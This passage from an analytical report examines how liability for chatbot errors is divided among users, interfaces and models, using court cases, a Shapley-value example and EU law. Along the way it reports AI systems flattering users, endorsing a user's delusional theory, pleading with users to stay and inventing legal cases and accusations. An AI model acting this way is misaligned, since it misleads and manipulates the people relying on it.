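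German law also made it easier to consider readers in general. The Munich court asked how a reasonable member of the public would understand the AI Overviews, without requiring proof that anyone had believed them. The Georgia court focused on Riehl because he was the only person who had received the answer.

British Columbia's law was closer to Georgia's because it required Moffatt to prove carelessness. It also required Moffatt's reliance on the answer to be reasonable, so the tribunal had to consider whether a customer should have checked the answer. The tribunal decided that point in Moffatt's favor on the facts of the case.

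The facts probably mattered as much in the other two cases. If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, Google could not have argued that its readers had inside knowledge or had seen repeated warnings. A similar answer was still appearing eight days after the publishers complained, which might have helped them prove negligence. They would still have needed evidence of what a careful company would have done, and possibly of their losses, so they could have lost on the grounds that had little to do with the reader.

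A German court's ruling on Riehl's conversation is harder to predict. The accusation against Walters came from no website, which is a strong reason to treat it as OpenAI's own statement. But German courts also interpret a statement in its context, which here included a warning below the text box and ChatGPT's earlier refusal to open the link. Walters would have been more likely to win an order against repeating the claim than damages, since he admitted that it had not harmed him.

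## Dividing responsibility and choosing remedies across the cases

Anyone choosing between remedies has to work out how much of an error came from the user, the interface or the model, though none of the three courts had to. In the table, foreseeing an error means knowing that errors of that kind were likely, since nobody could have predicted the exact words. The entries on prevention are rough judgments, because companies publish little about what their precautions cost.

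| Case | User | Interface | Model | Who could foresee it | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis trial | Left out symptoms, chose wrong suggestions | Plain chat window (effect untested) | Asked too little, mixed right and wrong suggestions | Provider, by testing with real people | Provider | Nobody in the trial; patients in real life |
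| AI search | Assumed something untrue | Put the answer above the evidence | Accepted the assumption | Google | Google | Searchers |
| Display experiments | Seldom opened links | Added persuasive explanations | Gave wrong answers | Provider | Provider | Nobody outside the experiments |
| Court filings | Did not look up the cases | Gave no sign that the cases were invented | Invented cases | Lawyers and provider | Lawyers | Lawyers, opponents and courts |
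| GPT-4o update | Rewarded agreeable replies | Collected ratings without reasons | Flattered and agreed | OpenAI | OpenAI | Users |
| Allan Brooks | Proposed and pursued the theory | Carried memory into new chats | Endorsed the theory | OpenAI | OpenAI | Brooks |
| Mathematical model | Stated opinions | Not included | Selected or invented evidence | Whoever knew how the bot chose evidence | The bot's designer | Nobody (simulated) |
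| Companion apps | Stayed, mostly from curiosity | Offered an ongoing relationship | Pleaded or promised more | App company | App company | Users |
| *Walters* | Entered a link and persisted | Accepted a link it could not open | Invented an accusation | OpenAI, and to some extent Riehl | OpenAI beforehand, Riehl afterwards | Walters, who admitted no harm from the answer |
| Munich | Searched with the word "scam" | Suggested that word | Confused two businesses | Google, at the latest after the complaint | Google | The publishers |
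| *Moffatt* | Relied on the answer | Put it on the airline's own site | Misstated the refund rule | Air Canada | Air Canada | Moffatt, then Air Canada |

In most of these cases, the company was better placed than the user to foresee and prevent the error, but somebody else suffered the harm, at least at first. The court filings are the main exception, because a lawyer can often look up a citation in minutes.

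### Causal share and leverage

A party's causal share is the part of an error attributed to it. Its leverage is the part of the error that fixing its contribution alone would remove. The two can differ a lot when contributions reinforce one another.

Suppose researchers start with a neutral question, a plain display and an honest model. They then swap in a leading question, an authoritative display and a sycophantic model, in every combination. The table gives invented figures for how much each combination raises the risk of a false belief.

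| What the researchers changed | Rise in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question | 5 |
| Display | 3 |
| Model | 10 |
| Question and display | 12 |
| Display and model | 20 |
| Question and model | 35 |
| All three | 55 |

The effects of the three changes made one at a time add up to only 18 points. The other 37 points come from combinations of changes, and there is no obvious way to divide them.

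The Shapley value is one way to divide responsibility. The researchers add the changes one at a time, record how much each raises the risk, and average each change's increase over every possible order. In one order, changing the question first raises the risk by 5 points, changing the display then adds 7, and changing the model adds 43, for a total of 55.

| Order | Question | Display | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
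| Question, display, model | 5 | 7 | 43 |
| Question, model, display | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Display, question, model | 9 | 3 | 43 |
| Display, model, question | 35 | 3 | 17 |
| Model, question, display | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Model, display, question | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **19** | **10.5** | **25.5** |

The user's share is therefore 19 of the 55 points (35%), the interface's is 10.5 (19%) and the model's is 25.5 (46%).

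Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply this method to damages that several wrongdoers caused together. They argue that each should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its involvement added, and they apply the same limits to every group of wrongdoers. The shares above satisfy all of these limits. For example, the model's 25.5 points lie between the 10 it causes alone and the 43 it adds to what the other two cause.

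Leverage gives different figures.

| What someone fixes | Risk that remains | Risk removed | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 43 | 25.5 |
| Question | 20 | 35 | 19 |
| Display | 35 | 20 | 10.5 |

The amounts removed add up to 98 points, more than the total of 55, because fixing any one contribution also prevents the combined effects that depend on it. The points from those effects therefore count more than once.

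How much a fix helps also depends on which other fixes are in place. Persuading users to ask neutral questions removes 35 points on its own, but only 9 if the company has already fixed the model. A company that controls both the model and the display, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, could remove 50 of the 55 points without help from users.

### Why neither figure settles blame

The calculation gives the same result whatever the people involved knew or intended. A student who half-remembers a saying and a propagandist who wants a false article might type the same leading question. Both would have a share of 19 points, but only the propagandist has done anything wrong.

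*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes wide agreement that someone must have made a causal difference to be responsible, but warns that a numerical score may be meaningful only as a ranking of causes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that the Shapley value can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to a shared task. It describes a framework by Franklin and colleagues in which causality is one of nine factors. The others include a person's role, knowledge, intent and capability, and whether the outcome was foreseeable.

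Ferey and Dehez allow a judge to weight the parties differently to reflect misconduct. In the example, 37 points come from combinations of contributions: 4 from the question and the display, 20 from the question and the model, 7 from the display and the model, and 6 that arise only when all three are present. The ordinary Shapley value splits each amount equally among the contributions involved. A judge who considered the user blameless could reassign the user's part of these points to the other two, which would change the shares to 5 for the user, 13.5 for the interface and 36.5 for the model.

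The experiment would not show which weights the judge should use. Even an innocent user would still be assigned the 5 points that the question caused by itself.

High leverage does not prove fault either. Frederick Riehl cleared up the error about Mark Walters with a phone call, but that doesn't mean he was at fault. Both figures also depend on which question is chosen as "neutral" and which model as "honest" for comparison. Parikh's experiment showed how much a different neutral wording can change a result.

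### Theories of responsibility

On a traditional view, people are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. Matthias uses this principle in *The responsibility gap* to explain how responsibility passes from a manufacturer to a user. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, so a person who follows it can predict and control the result. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

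A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not transfer control in this way, because it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Brooks therefore had much less control over his error than ChatGPT's terms of use might suggest. The lawyers who signed unchecked filings had more control than he did, because they could have looked up the cases or declined to sign.

Matthias argues that when a machine learns, nobody may have enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. Suppose an elevator adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day keeps an executive waiting half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

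The gap is narrower for most of the chatbots discussed here. Providers usually train and test a model before releasing it, which gives them a chance to catch problems first. They can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did within days of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invented things, even though no engineer could have predicted the accusation against Walters. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an unpredictable elevator without properly disclosing its dangers. Similarly, a provider might be responsible for releasing a chatbot without reasonable precautions, even if nobody chose its exact words.

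The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" puts less emphasis on wrongdoing. Calabresi and Hirschoff contrast it with the American judge Learned Hand's test, under which someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For example, a 1% chance of losing €10,000 would justify a precaution costing up to €100. The Hand test requires the court to do this calculation. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result, then make that party bear the loss.

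The company can usually prevent misleading outputs with less total effort than users can. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question. If a million users did that once a day, they would spend about 17,000 hours a day checking, whereas a company can improve a model or display once for everyone. But improvements can also introduce errors. The checking methods that Wang and colleagues tested caught false premises but also disputed many true ones.

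Comparative fault divides a loss according to how badly each party, including the victim, behaved. Ferey and Dehez take an example from the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US law. A parks dangerously and B carelessly crashes into A's car. While B is standing in the road inspecting the damage, C carelessly hits B. All three contributed to B's injuries, but only A and B caused the damage to B's car, so C should not pay for B's car. The Restatement first separates the losses by cause, then divides each one by responsibility, so B bears part of both.

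Users may also have a duty to prompt and check with care. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, propose that users should:

- leave room for the possibility that they are wrong;
- ask the model to distinguish what is established from what is uncertain;
- ask for sources and check them;
- avoid framing a request so as to create false authority;
- give the model only tasks it is suited to.

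A user could, for example, ask for the range of views on "climate lockdowns" and which parts rest on evidence, rather than for evidence that they are necessary. Sandeep Seth broke several of these rules when he asked a model for a judge's order in favour of his side. Asking a model to act as a judge does not give it the knowledge a judge would have.

Germani and Spitale also think that a user who seeks confirmation of a belief and presents the result as objective engages in "epistemic deception", even if unintentionally. That seems too harsh on people who don't realise that their question is loaded, and Leung and Urminsky found that few people said they had searched to confirm a belief. Germani and Spitale are more persuasive about people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer, for whom they shift more of the burden to the system's sources and design. They also hold developers, institutions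 and society responsible, and argue that good prompting cannot make up for a badly designed system.

These principles conflict less if we separate who should pay for a loss from who is to blame for it. Calabresi's principle is a good starting point for deciding who pays, because it encourages whoever can most easily take precautions to take them. Blame depends more on control and knowledge. Air Canada could therefore owe Moffatt money even if none of its employees had behaved badly, while a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases should bear both the cost and the blame. Comparative fault is most useful when the victim was also careless.

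### What the law does with shared causes

Courts can make each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Alternatively, under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. The second approach protects the victim if one wrongdoer has no money.

Suppose a user loses €5,500 and a court divides responsibility in the same proportions as the Shapley shares. If the user was at fault, they would bear €1,900. They could claim the other €3,600 from either the model's provider or the company responsible for the interface, and the two companies would divide that amount between themselves.

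The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), takes this approach. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software as a product. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product can count as the manufacturer, so a business could not avoid liability just because another company built its chatbot.

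Several provisions affect jointly produced errors:

- **The user:** a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. Merely contributing to the harm is not enough, so an innocent leading question should not reduce it.
- **Other people:** a third party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the victim.
- **Contract terms:** a company cannot use them to exclude or limit its liability.
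- **Proof:** the victim must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it.

The adopted text of the same law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds in its explanatory recitals that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would therefore probably be weaker in a similar European case.

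The directive would not help most of the people in the table, even if the same events happened again. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A delusion that put someone in hospital might qualify, but Moffatt's lost refund and the Munich publishers' damaged reputation would not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

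It is also unclear whether a false answer can count as a defect. According to the recitals, AI systems are products but information is not. A provider could argue that bad medical advice from a chatbot is information, like a mistake in a book. An injured user could reply that the defect lies in the system that generated it. The user's argument is stronger when the problem is a general tendency, such as sycophancy, rather than one wrong fact. A newer model's better performance would not by itself prove the older one defective.

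Countries also have to write the directive into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems in Germany from 9 December. The Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm rather than compensating people for it. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee the systems, notice their own automation bias and override the output. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

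These duties would have changed few of the cases. The high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients and research tools for judges, but not ordinary chatbots or lawyers' use of them. A person using a chatbot privately does not count as a deployer. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the authorities began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

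A separate directive on AI liability might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. This reply is incomplete because a rule about how companies design AI systems does not by itself compensate people harmed by those systems.

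### Choosing remedies

The table matches remedies to the points where they would act. Its last two columns are judgments based on the evidence from each case.

| Point in the chain | Remedy | Cases it would probably have changed | Cases it would have changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Have the chatbot ask for missing facts; encourage neutral questions in a new chat | Self-diagnosis, Brooks, some AI searches | *Moffatt*, where the question was reasonable |
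| Model | Train it to agree less and admit when it has found nothing; rule out pleas to stay | AI search, *Mata*, *Walters*, Brooks, companion apps | Patients' difficulty in choosing among suggestions |
| Display | Show which tools are missing; link citations to the full text | *Walters*, court filings | Munich, where a source seemed to confirm the error |
| Training signal | Give approval less weight; test for sycophancy before release | GPT-4o update | *Moffatt*, Munich |
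| Liability | Make companies compensate people or stop repeating false claims | *Moffatt*, Munich | Court filings, where the lawyers already had a clear duty |

Companies should generally start by improving the model and the display, because users cannot change either and one improvement can help everyone. The best changes, such as telling users when a search has found nothing or a tool is missing, inform them without making the chatbot refuse more often.

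Changing the training signal takes longer to affect users, but it can prevent the same problem from returning in the next model. If a company only adds an instruction to agree less and keeps rewarding agreement in training, the training works against the instruction. For companion apps, managers may also need to stop judging success by session length.

Users should be encouraged to ask better questions, but relying on this is unreasonable when they do not know what they have left out. In those cases the chatbot should ask the questions, as in SymptomAI. Lawyers, by contrast, should keep their duty to check citations even if the tools improve.

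People in the self-diagnosis trial could also barely tell the chatbot's right suggestions from its wrong ones, and none of these remedies clearly solves that problem. Showing fewer suggestions, with a reason for and against each, might help. Researchers would need to test this with real users, because explanations can also increase overreliance.

Liability is most useful where a company profits from the behaviour that misleads people, or where the person harmed never used the product. It can also make companies too cautious, especially if they have to pay even for errors they couldn't have prevented. Reducing compensation when a user was careless probably gives users little extra reason to check outputs, since they already risk being misled if they don't.

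For small financial losses, a cheap way to complain may matter more than a new liability law. Moffatt's loss was too small to justify an ordinary lawsuit but large enough to justify a claim before British Columbia's tribunal.
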